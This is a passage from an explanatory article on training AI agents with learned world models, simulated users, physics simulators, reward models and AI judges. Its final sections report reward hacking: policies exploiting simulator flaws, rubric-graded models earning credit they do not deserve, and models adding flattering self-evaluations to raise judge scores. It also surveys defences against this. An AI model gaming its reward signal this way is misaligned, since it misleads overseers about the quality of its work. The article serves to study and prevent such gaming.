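The models' predictions tend to differ most where data are scarce, so penalizing those differences keeps the policy near situations the data cover. Five models take about five times as much computing as one. If the penalty weight λ is too high, the policy also avoids good options that nobody has tried, and if the data lead all the models to the same wrong prediction, the penalty is zero. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a related method for robots, with one extra network that estimates how unreliable each predicted video clip is and adjusts the reward accordingly. Training this network requires recordings of real successes and failures to compare with the model's predictions.

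The most direct way to correct a world model's mistakes is to collect new real-world data. The humanoid robot's developers took the policies that exploited teleporting boxes in the world model, ran them on the real robot, and used the recordings to correct the model. This takes time on real equipment, and someone has to carry out a plan that may well fail. Failure is acceptable with a cardboard box, but much less so with a power grid or a military operation. The corrected model may also contain other errors that the next policy will exploit, as happened after KataGo was patched.

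### Simulated people

In customer service, surveys and conversation, the environment a world model has to predict is a person. Developers often instruct a language model to play the customer, survey respondent or chat user.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how closely simulated customers resemble people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests for an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. They gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They scored likeness from 0 to 100, based on style, the way customers give information, requests for clarification, reactions to mistakes, the agent's success rate and the customers' ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

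The simulated customers were too easy to serve. The agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of those by GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained. The human participants were playing a role too, so real customers may differ from both groups.

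Simulated customers also distort comparisons. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on the shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulators matched speakers of African American and Indian English least well. Rankings may be more reliable than absolute scores. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that simulated and real users ranked AI assistants in much the same order in *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covered mathematics tutoring and document writing.

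For surveys, some researchers build a "digital twin" of each respondent by giving a language model that person's earlier answers. One early project used two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the project's twins predicted people's answers on a large American social survey 83% as accurately as people repeated their own, compared with 74% for models given only demographic details. On economic games, the twins reached 66%.

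A broader test was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions, and ran 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes on both the people and their twins.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
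| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Language model with demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding the 500 answers to demographics barely improved accuracy, though it did improve the correlation. The twins' error in predicting a whole group's average answer was about as large as the error from asking ten randomly chosen people. A company needs far more precision than that to tell which of two advertisements will do slightly better.

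An agent may still learn something useful from an inaccurate simulated person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with real people. They trained copies of one small chat assistant against different simulated users, with the same AI judges supplying the reward. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model further trained on the users' side of real conversations with chatbots. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn.

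The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance, even though its score in conversations with that simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant trained with the simulator fitted to real conversations won 58.1%. On a separate benchmark of real user requests, a larger fitted simulator produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing simulator made no significant difference.

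The study covered writing tasks and a model with only 3 billion parameters. It did not train an assistant on live conversations, so it cannot show how far the better simulator fell short of real people. It does show that scores from simulated users can rise by 20 points without people noticing any improvement.

Training on real conversations did not produce a simulator that worked in every setting. UserLM, a simulator trained on the same public collection of chats that Suh and colleagues used, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index for customer service. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues blame its trouble following complex instructions, and the mismatch between open-ended chat and airline bookings probably contributed.

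### World models as a substitute for costly trials

Sherry Yang, a computer scientist at New York University, makes the general case for learned models in the position paper *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026). She observes that AI agents became superhuman where actions are quick and easy to try, as in games, mathematics and coding contests. She argues that the main obstacle elsewhere is the time and other resources each trial requires. A robot moves in real time, training a machine-learning model can take days, and checking a scientific result can take months.

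Slow results cause a technical problem as well as a delay, because reinforcement learning works best when the results come from the current policy. If they take weeks to arrive, the policy may have changed so much that the usual mathematical corrections for the difference become unstable.

Yang proposes that agents should train mostly inside a world model and act in the real world only occasionally. The real results would improve both the agent and the world model. Her world model predicts events and rewards and generates realistic tasks. It may also predict the resources each action requires, so that an agent can try actions that need fewer resources first.

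Timothy B. Lee's complaint that building a simulator takes data from the domain being simulated also applies to learned models, and data are scarcest where trials are expensive. Yang accepts much of this. She calls the lack of experimental data a fundamental challenge in science and engineering, and adds that errors compound over long plans, agents may exploit flaws in simulated users, and rare, high-stakes failures are hard to model. She proposes labeling existing videos with the actions that people in them appear to take, and automatically recording laboratory and engineering work as it happens.

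Experiments with learned models give this plan partial support. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Dreamer 4's world model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, but with the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. It recovered over 80% of the benefit of having all the actions. In another test, they trained the model on video of the Nether and the End, two regions very different from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, but on actions only from the ordinary landscape. It predicted the effects of actions in both regions fairly well. Without any video of the Nether, its predictions there were poor.

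The Qwen team's results also suggest that a learned simulator can extend to new kinds of tasks with little data. The team's simulator produced 4,000 practice environments for office-style tasks from a small number of real sessions, though it had never trained on tasks of that kind. When the team ran the last stage of a simulator's training on command-line data alone, its predictions for web search and software engineering improved by more than 11 points each. But office tasks and command lines both belong to the well-documented field of software. Years of recorded experiments might provide enough data to simulate a chemistry laboratory that makes similar compounds every week, but no comparable record exists for a product that nobody has sold before.

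In her own experiment, Yang trained video models of between 600 million and 8 billion parameters, and their prediction error kept falling as they got larger. This is evidence that larger models predict their training data better, but she did not test whether agents trained inside them perform better. She regards an agent's performance in the real world as the best test of a world model, so even checking the model requires some of the real-world trials it was meant to avoid.

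## Robots trained in simulation

Robot simulators use the equations of mechanics to compute how a machine and its surroundings move. Unlike a world model, a simulator does not have to learn these equations from data, because they are already known. But it solves them only approximately, and it needs numbers, such as the friction of a floor, that somebody has to measure or guess. The sim-to-real gap is the performance lost when a policy trained in simulation runs a real machine. Most of the robots below use the simulator only in training and then act without search, so nothing corrects the bad habits they learned in simulation.

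### What a physics simulator gets wrong

Contact is the hardest thing to simulate. When a finger presses on an object, both deform, the friction depends on how fast they slide, and the surfaces stick, slip and separate in turn. To run fast, a simulator usually treats both as rigid bodies that touch at a few points. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, blame this simplification for unstable grasps and for internal forces that real objects would not produce. Their survey describes many other errors, including these:

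- **Physical constants.** Friction and mass are hard to measure exactly, and parts change as they wear and warm up.
- **Motors.** Most simulators assume that a motor responds at once and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag, and they weaken as the battery drains.
- **Delay.** Messages inside a real robot can arrive late or not at all.
- **Cameras.** Simpler simulators leave out lens flare and the distortion that a moving camera causes.

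Training amplifies these errors because a policy will exploit any mistake in the simulator that raises its reward, as policies do in learned world models. But not every error matters. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the difference between the two environments from the difference in how well one policy π does in them:

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Only the gap between simulation and reality in J, the expected total reward, has to be small. A simulator can get the colour of the floor wrong without affecting a robot that walks without cameras, but leaving out a motor delay of a few hundredths of a second may make the robot fall.

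### Randomising one parameter

A foot slips when it pushes sideways with more force than the friction coefficient times the force pressing it down. If a robot weighs 150 newtons, its feet can push sideways with a total of 150 newtons at a coefficient of 1.0, but only 90 at 0.6. A policy trained only at 1.0 may learn a gait that needs 120 newtons, because that gait never slips in training.

Domain randomisation draws a new coefficient at the start of each episode (one simulated attempt at the task) and trains the policy to maximise its average reward over all the draws. Suppose a fast gait scores 10 points when the coefficient is at least 0.8 but falls over and scores nothing below that, while a careful gait scores 8 points on any floor.

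| Range of friction in training | Average for the fast gait | Average for the careful gait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 only | 10 | 8 |
| 0.78 to 1.0 | 9.1 | 8 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 5 | 8 |

Training therefore produces the careful gait only with the widest range. With the middle range, it keeps the fast gait, even though that gait falls on 9% of the simulated floors. The careful gait scores two points lower than the fast gait on every dry floor. A policy with a memory of its recent movements can avoid part of this loss by starting carefully and speeding up if its feet don't slip.

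In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this comparison on a four-legged robot. They trained one policy with a coefficient of 1.0 and the other with values between 0.6 and 1.0, and varied the masses and lengths of the robot's parts for both. Training took 250 million steps across 8,192 simulated copies of the robot, which ran in about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card. At 50 steps a second, a typical rate for such robots, one real robot would need 58 days.

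On a wet vinyl sheet, the fixed-friction policy fell in 3 of 10 trials and the other policy in none. On carpet there was no clear difference. The vinyl result is in the expected direction but is weak evidence, because if the two policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still happen to the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten.

The team's test on a slope was more decisive. A policy trained on flat ground without randomisation fell in 9 of 10 attempts to walk across the slope. A policy trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees either crossed it or stopped partway and stood still. Naik and colleagues suspect that this policy learned in simulation to avoid the penalty for falling by stopping, which would be a mild case of reward hacking.

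### Measuring, correcting and teaching

Randomisation works best around a simulator that is already roughly right, so most teams begin by measuring the real robot, a step called system identification. They send the same commands to the real and simulated robots and adjust the simulation until the movements match. However, matching the movements may not identify the true physical properties. A block that resists a push might be heavy or have a rough underside, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that many combinations of mass and friction produce the same motion.

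When the simulator's equations are wrong in kind, better numbers do not help. Engineers can then train a network on the difference between the simulator's predictions and real recordings, and add its output to the simulator's:

next state = simulator(state, action) + correction(state, action)

Researchers have used such corrections for the air forces on fast drones and for soft robot arms, which bend in ways that rigid-body equations do not describe. Unlike plain randomisation, this method needs real data from the relevant situations.

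Another method relies on having complete information about the simulated world. A teacher policy trains with access to properties that the real robot's sensors can't measure, such as the exact friction under each foot. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher's actions using only ordinary sensor readings, so it has to infer the hidden properties from what happened in the last few moments.

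In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used a related method to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters. Only the value network, which the robot does not need after training, received the true parameters, and the policy had a memory instead. They did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms followed visibly different paths when given the same commands. They then held some parameters fixed in training to see which ones mattered.

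| Randomisation in training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 95 parameters | 89% | 28 |
| Mass of the arm's parts fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Friction of the puck fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| No noise in the sensor readings | 25% | 12 |

Success fell most when training did not randomise delay or sensor noise, which are not part of the mechanics. A simpler network without memory succeeded in 8 of 12 trials with randomisation and in none of 10 without it. The full policy kept its success rate when the team stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, although the simulation had included no puck like it.

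Later projects show that choosing what to randomise takes trial and error on real robots. *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement* (2021) found that a real two-legged robot failed more often after training without varied friction, stiffness or play in the motors. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), by contrast, reports no clear real-world benefit from randomising the settings that control the motors' response. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid's ankles were far too stiff when the final policy first ran on the real machine. The team fixed this by adding rough ground to the simulator, which exposed the policy to a wider range of ankle angles.

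### Why a wrong simulator can be enough

*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) explains that randomisation trains a policy to cope with many different simulated worlds, in the hope that the real world will resemble one of them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They treat the simulator as a family of possible worlds, assume that the real world is one of them, and measure how much reward a policy trained with randomisation loses compared with the best possible policy for the real world.

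If the family of worlds is finite or varies smoothly enough, the loss over H steps grows at most roughly in proportion to √H. Ignoring constant factors, the loss is at most 10 units over 100 steps and 100 units over 10,000 steps, so the limit per step falls from 0.1 units to 0.01. A policy with memory can achieve this without training on the real robot, because it can use its early steps to find out which world it is in and then act accordingly.

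Besides membership, the result requires that the policy be able to get from any situation to any other in a limited time. A robot arm can always move back to where it started, so it can recover from an exploratory mistake with little loss. Chen and colleagues construct a family that lacks this property, in which the loss grows in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

### The cube-solving hand

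OpenAI's robot hand, which Timothy B. Lee cited as a success for simulation, is the best-documented test of these ideas on a hard task. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) calibrated the simulated hand carefully but made only a rough model of the cube, because they saw no way to simulate it accurately. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them with five fingers without dropping the cube.

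The researchers automated the choice of parameter ranges. Each parameter starts at one value, usually measured on the real hand. Periodically, the program fixes a parameter at the edge of its range and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well and shrinks if it does badly. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the true value is about 9.8) and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. Training had used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

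In the real-world test, each policy had ten attempts at one fixed sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, 43 steps in total. Completing it is as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube.

| Policy | Average steps completed | Reached half of the sequence | Completed the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks of training | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
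| Automatic ranges, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, with cameras alone tracking the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first three rows, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. The best policy completed the sequence in two of ten attempts, which showed that transfer from simulation was possible but did not establish that it was reliable.

Scores in simulation were a poor guide to performance on the robot. On an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions, the policy trained with hand-chosen randomisation ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation and 2.7 on the robot. The best policy trained with automatically set ranges averaged 46.7 and 32.0. Akkaya and colleagues also reran a policy from an earlier OpenAI project, which had originally averaged 18.8 on the robot. On the rerun it averaged 4.0, presumably because the hardware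 had changed. A vision network trained without randomisation also did far worse on real images, misjudging the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulated images and 129 degrees in real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

There is also evidence that the policy used its memory as the theory requires. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. A small network given only the policy's memory could soon predict, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained the policy to store this information.

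### Walking, flying and humanoids

Simulation has worked most reliably for walking and flying robots. Aljalbout and colleagues credit simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips with producing four-legged robots that walk very robustly over difficult terrain and drone controllers that beat human champions at racing. Both lines of work combined measurements of the real machine with randomised simulator settings, which can vary widely. *CTBC* (2025), about a two-legged robot on wheels that climbs obstacles without seeing them, lists friction from 0.2 to 1.6, motor strength within 20% of normal, delays of up to 20 milliseconds and a shove every eight seconds.

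Humanoids have now reached a similar stage in plain walking. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports that one controller completed every task on seven humanoid robots. All seven followed commanded speeds less accurately in reality than in simulation, and the size of the gap varied a great deal. The researchers attribute part of the variation to each robot's motors and mechanics.

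Results are less consistent on tasks that involve an object. In *Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid trained in simulation returned the shuttlecock in nine of ten trials with a forehand lift and seven of ten with a backhand lift. With so few trials, the true success rate for the forehand lift could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. *HuGo* (2026), in which a language model writes the robot's high-level policy as code, tested each policy in 15 trials on a humanoid. The best policies succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one handling task and 66.7% on another, close to their results in simulation, but some other policies that had done well in simulation succeeded less often on the hardware.

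Both HuGo and *SUGAR* (2026), which tested a simulation-trained humanoid on six handling tasks, used motion capture, which gives the robot positions measured by external trackers. This removes the gap between simulated and real perception and leaves only the gap in physics. *Zero-HLM* (2026) addressed both gaps. It rebuilds a real scene as a simulation, including hinged and other moving parts, and trains only there. Across five settings that tested generalisation, it raised real-world success from 23% to 69% without further demonstrations on a real robot.

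### Why walking came before handling

Most of the physics needed to simulate a walking robot is in its own body, which is nearly rigid and whose makers have the drawings. A few numbers describe the ground well enough. Naik and colleagues trained camera-free policies on a flat, simple simulated surface, and the one trained with varied friction crossed concrete, asphalt, pebbles, grass and sand outdoors without falling. A walking robot can also usually correct a bad step with the next one.

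A robot that handles objects faces different physics with each one, because a mug, a towel and a ripe tomato differ in shape, weight, friction and softness. Most of the task involves contact, which simulators model worst. The robot generally needs cameras too. A towel can fold in endless ways, so no short list of parameters to randomise can describe it. Naik and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about simulation, say it may not handle non-rigid objects well. In February 2026, Yang wrote that nobody had yet built robots that reliably do household chores.

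Several groups now add learning on the real robot to capture details that the simulations lack, such as how a particular drawer sticks. Aljalbout and colleagues describe projects that train one policy on simulated and real data together, that train a policy in simulation and then learn a correction to it in the real world, or that use simulation only to teach the robot how to explore before it practises for real.

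A robot trained outside the simulator loses its automatic verifier as well as its fast trials. The simulator tracks the exact position of every object and which surfaces touch, so it can compute the reward at each step, and it can reset everything for the next attempt. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real sensors often cannot measure what these rewards depend on, and that some of the resets are physically impossible. When a real robot learns to fold a towel, a person or another program has to judge whether the towel is folded, and someone has to unfold it before the next attempt.

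### Markets and conversations

Robotics shows that a physical simulator doesn't have to be perfect for a policy trained in it to work in the real world. The cube's simulated physics was deliberately inaccurate, and the policy still worked on the real robot some of the time. Whether this result extends to simulated markets or conversations depends on why the method worked. In robotics, the equations of mechanics were known, and the unknowns were a limited list of numbers (95 for Peng and colleagues) whose plausible ranges engineers could guess or measure.

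Some economic problems have this structure. A shop deciding how much stock to order knows how its stock changes with each sale and delivery. It doesn't know how many customers will come or how late the supplier will be, but it can randomise both in simulation.

Randomisation can even help when the unknown is a person. In the ultimatum game, self-play leads to an offer of 1 coin out of 100, which earned an average of 9.9 coins with the invented acceptance rates used earlier. If a program instead trains against responders whose smallest acceptable offer is spread evenly between 0 and 50 coins, an offer of x coins earns (100 − x) × x/50 on average, which is highest at x = 50. The program therefore offers half and keeps 50 coins, not far below the 57 it could expect from offering 40 if it knew the true rates. The Diplomacy programs did something similar when they planned with a range of assumptions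 about how closely players calculate. A policy with memory might also infer what kind of customer it is talking to, much as the robot hand inferred the size of the cube.

The ultimatum game is easy, however, because one number describes the responder and nearly everybody falls within the range. Nobody knows which numbers to vary for an open conversation, and varying whatever is easy to vary may not cover the real case. Language models that play customers differ from one another, but they tend to share the same faults, so a mixture of them may not include one that behaves like a real customer.

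People also adapt to the policy, whereas a floor's friction stays the same however many robots learn to walk on it. Buyers who notice that a sales program always gives a discount at the third refusal will refuse three times. The simulator would have to include how people adapt to a policy that does not exist yet. Even within robotics, Aljalbout and colleagues treat human behaviour as a separate source of the gap between simulation and reality. Simulators usually replace people with simple figures that follow preset movements, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

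The theorem of Chen and colleagues requires that a system be able to return to earlier situations, which is a further obstacle. A robot arm that misjudges a puck can try again, but a company can't undo the loss of a customer's trust, and an army can't undo a war it started to find out how the enemy reacts. Irreversibility also prevents the repeated measurements that engineers use to set their ranges. They can run a motor a hundred times in an afternoon, but can't rerun an election to see how turnout responds to a slogan.

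Knowing the equations is not always enough either. Yang notes that scientific simulations often diverge from real experiments because the real process is more complex than the model. It is therefore more useful to ask whether someone can write down a family of simulators that includes reality than whether a system is physical or social. This seems plausible for stock control and routine customer service, because companies have many records for setting the simulators' parameter ranges and can tolerate small mistakes while they test. Even there, fitting the simulators to real data probably matters more than varying them, since only the simulated user fitted to real conversations produced a writing assistant that people preferred.

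## Reward models and AI judges

No program can reliably tell a good essay or a sound diagnosis from a bad one, but people often can. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so designers build substitutes. A reward model is a network that learns from human judgments to predict how good an output is. An AI judge is a general language model that grades outputs on request, often against written criteria. Either can do the job of an automatic verifier by scoring every attempt a search produces. But their scores contain errors, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring outputs tends to select ones whose scores are too high.

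### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to give each one a consistent mark. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores imply a probability for the annotator's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

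This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log P for the choices the annotators made. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2 and the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores change little. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is 2.7 times as strong. Only differences between scores count, so the zero point is arbitrary. The same method works with other labels, such as users' ratings of a chatbot or a record of which message changed more readers' minds.

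The reward model then stays fixed while trainers optimise a language model against it. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far either method shifts the distribution of answers from the original model's, the same quantity used to keep the Diplomacy programs close to human play. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

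### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

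The smaller models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 10 answers gains 0.90, the best of 1,400 gains 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains 1.16. In the second formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

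Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence made training settle earlier but did not help the policy reach a higher gold score.

Independent, normally distributed noise alone can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus such noise, and that quality is also normally distributed, with the same variance. Half of any lead in score then reflects a real lead in quality, on average, so choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality on average. For quality to fall, either the reward model's errors must be unusually large among the highest-scoring answers, or the search must have found a kind of answer that the model overrates.

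Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize, and that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy among the best answers, because a trained policy mostly produces such answers.

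Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, for example, the limit with 300,000 comparisons is about 4.2 standard deviations, and choosing the best of more than about 16,000 answers can't raise it. Raising the limit by one standard deviation would take about a hundred times as many comparisons.

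In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with √log M. For the smallest reward models, a plain log M fitted about as well. Both curves flatten quickly. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy, so the exact formula may change. If the result holds, it supports the weak form of the sceptical argument, that learned scores can guide a search but each further improvement requires many times more human judgment than the last. AlphaZero did not face this limit because the rules of chess determined the result of every game it played.

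### Judges that read

AI judges need little or no training data of their own, since a capable language model can already comment on an answer. In pairwise grading, the judge picks the better of two answers. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, and the order of the answers tends to affect their choice. Running the comparison again with the order reversed deals with the order bias but not the length bias.

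Grading against written criteria, also known as a rubric, breaks the judgment into smaller questions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turned such lists into a training signal. Each prompt comes with criteria, each criterion has a weight w, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it (s = 1) or not (s = 0):

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

For a parent's question about a child's fever, the criteria might be "says when to seek emergency care" (weight 5), "gives the dose by body weight" (weight 3) and "uses plain language" (weight 2). An answer that meets only the first and third criteria gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. In another version, the judge reads the criteria and gives the whole answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

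A third kind of judge is a model trained to check reasoning, which scores each step of a solution or the whole argument. In contest mathematics, trainers can produce its training labels automatically by having a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the known answer. A step that nearly always leads to a wrong answer is probably a mistake. A proof has no final answer to compare, so somebody who understands it has to mark the steps.

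### Training on a judge's grades

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using one AI judge to supply the reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in training, checked the results. Before training, the team compared candidate judges' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on 1,000 medical prompts.

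| Judge | Verdicts that match the panel's | Credit given where the panel refused it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% |

The panel's members were also imperfect, scoring between 79.4 and 81.3 against human experts on a measure of agreement where 100 is a perfect match. Experts score about as high against one another. On these questions, a good AI judge is therefore roughly as reliable as a second expert, but neither can be checked against an exact answer.

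The researchers trained some copies with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The team also measured how often all three panel members rejected the credit the policy had just begun to earn on a criterion. In medicine, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65% later with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

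The medical models were then tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The copy trained with the strong judge improved until training ended, reaching 0.316. The copy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Training on AI grades therefore improved performance on an outside test of open-ended work, and a better judge made the improvement larger and longer-lasting.

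Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall in a newer 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers during training. Every 20 steps, the team had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much per word, grade its answers to a harder set of medical questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240. The score from Claude then peaked at 31.2% and fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak. A constant bias in a judge would shift the score of every version of the model by the same amount, so it could not by itself produce a peak followed by a fall.

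### How answers earn credit they don't deserve

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that judges had wrongly credited by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, such as a reason or qualification that a generous reader might fill in. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

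A judge that applies the criteria correctly can still reward the wrong thing, because a list of criteria is a proxy for a good answer. The researchers asked the same three-model panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the untrained original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it wasn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

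The lists probably caused this because they mostly rewarded answers for including things. About 90% of their weight went to criteria such as containing a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. Training made the answers longer and added more claims, including more false ones. The panel's verdict without criteria could also be biased, but AI judges usually favour long answers, and this panel preferred the shorter ones.

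This also makes the HealthBench gains harder to interpret. Its criteria come from physicians, but about three quarters of their weight also rewards answers for including something, so part of the gain may come from answers that include more.

Models also learn templates. Yang and colleagues point out that many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across thousands of prompts, so a policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary earns credit on all of them. Their model's answers became more uniform late in training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier project in which models added long, flattering evaluations of their own answers to raise the judge's scores.

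### Defences

A trainer who can detect the peak can stop there. A panel of expensive judges can show it, but Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the criteria in view, and they measure how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the criteria. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns what the criteria require. When they stop converging, further training is probably raising only the training score. In all four of the main training runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

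Yang and colleagues make the list of criteria harder to exploit by deleting a random 30–50% of it at every training step. They score all answers to a prompt against the same shortened list, so the scores stay comparable. Random deletion would too rarely remove a requirement that the list states in three different wordings. If each criterion has a 50% chance of deletion, all three copies disappear only 12.5% of the time, so a second version of the method deletes similar criteria together.

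On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% when half the criteria were randomly deleted, compared with 50.4% without deletion. But ordinary training had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it then would have given a higher score than either. Random deletion slows the decline, which is useful when no stronger judge is used to monitor training.

*RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a list of grading criteria and fixes them before training starts. Trainers can also add criteria that subtract credit for tricks, but only for tricks they already know about. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge and tests whether an automated detector flags when a policy begins to exploit them.

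### One good candidate in a thousand

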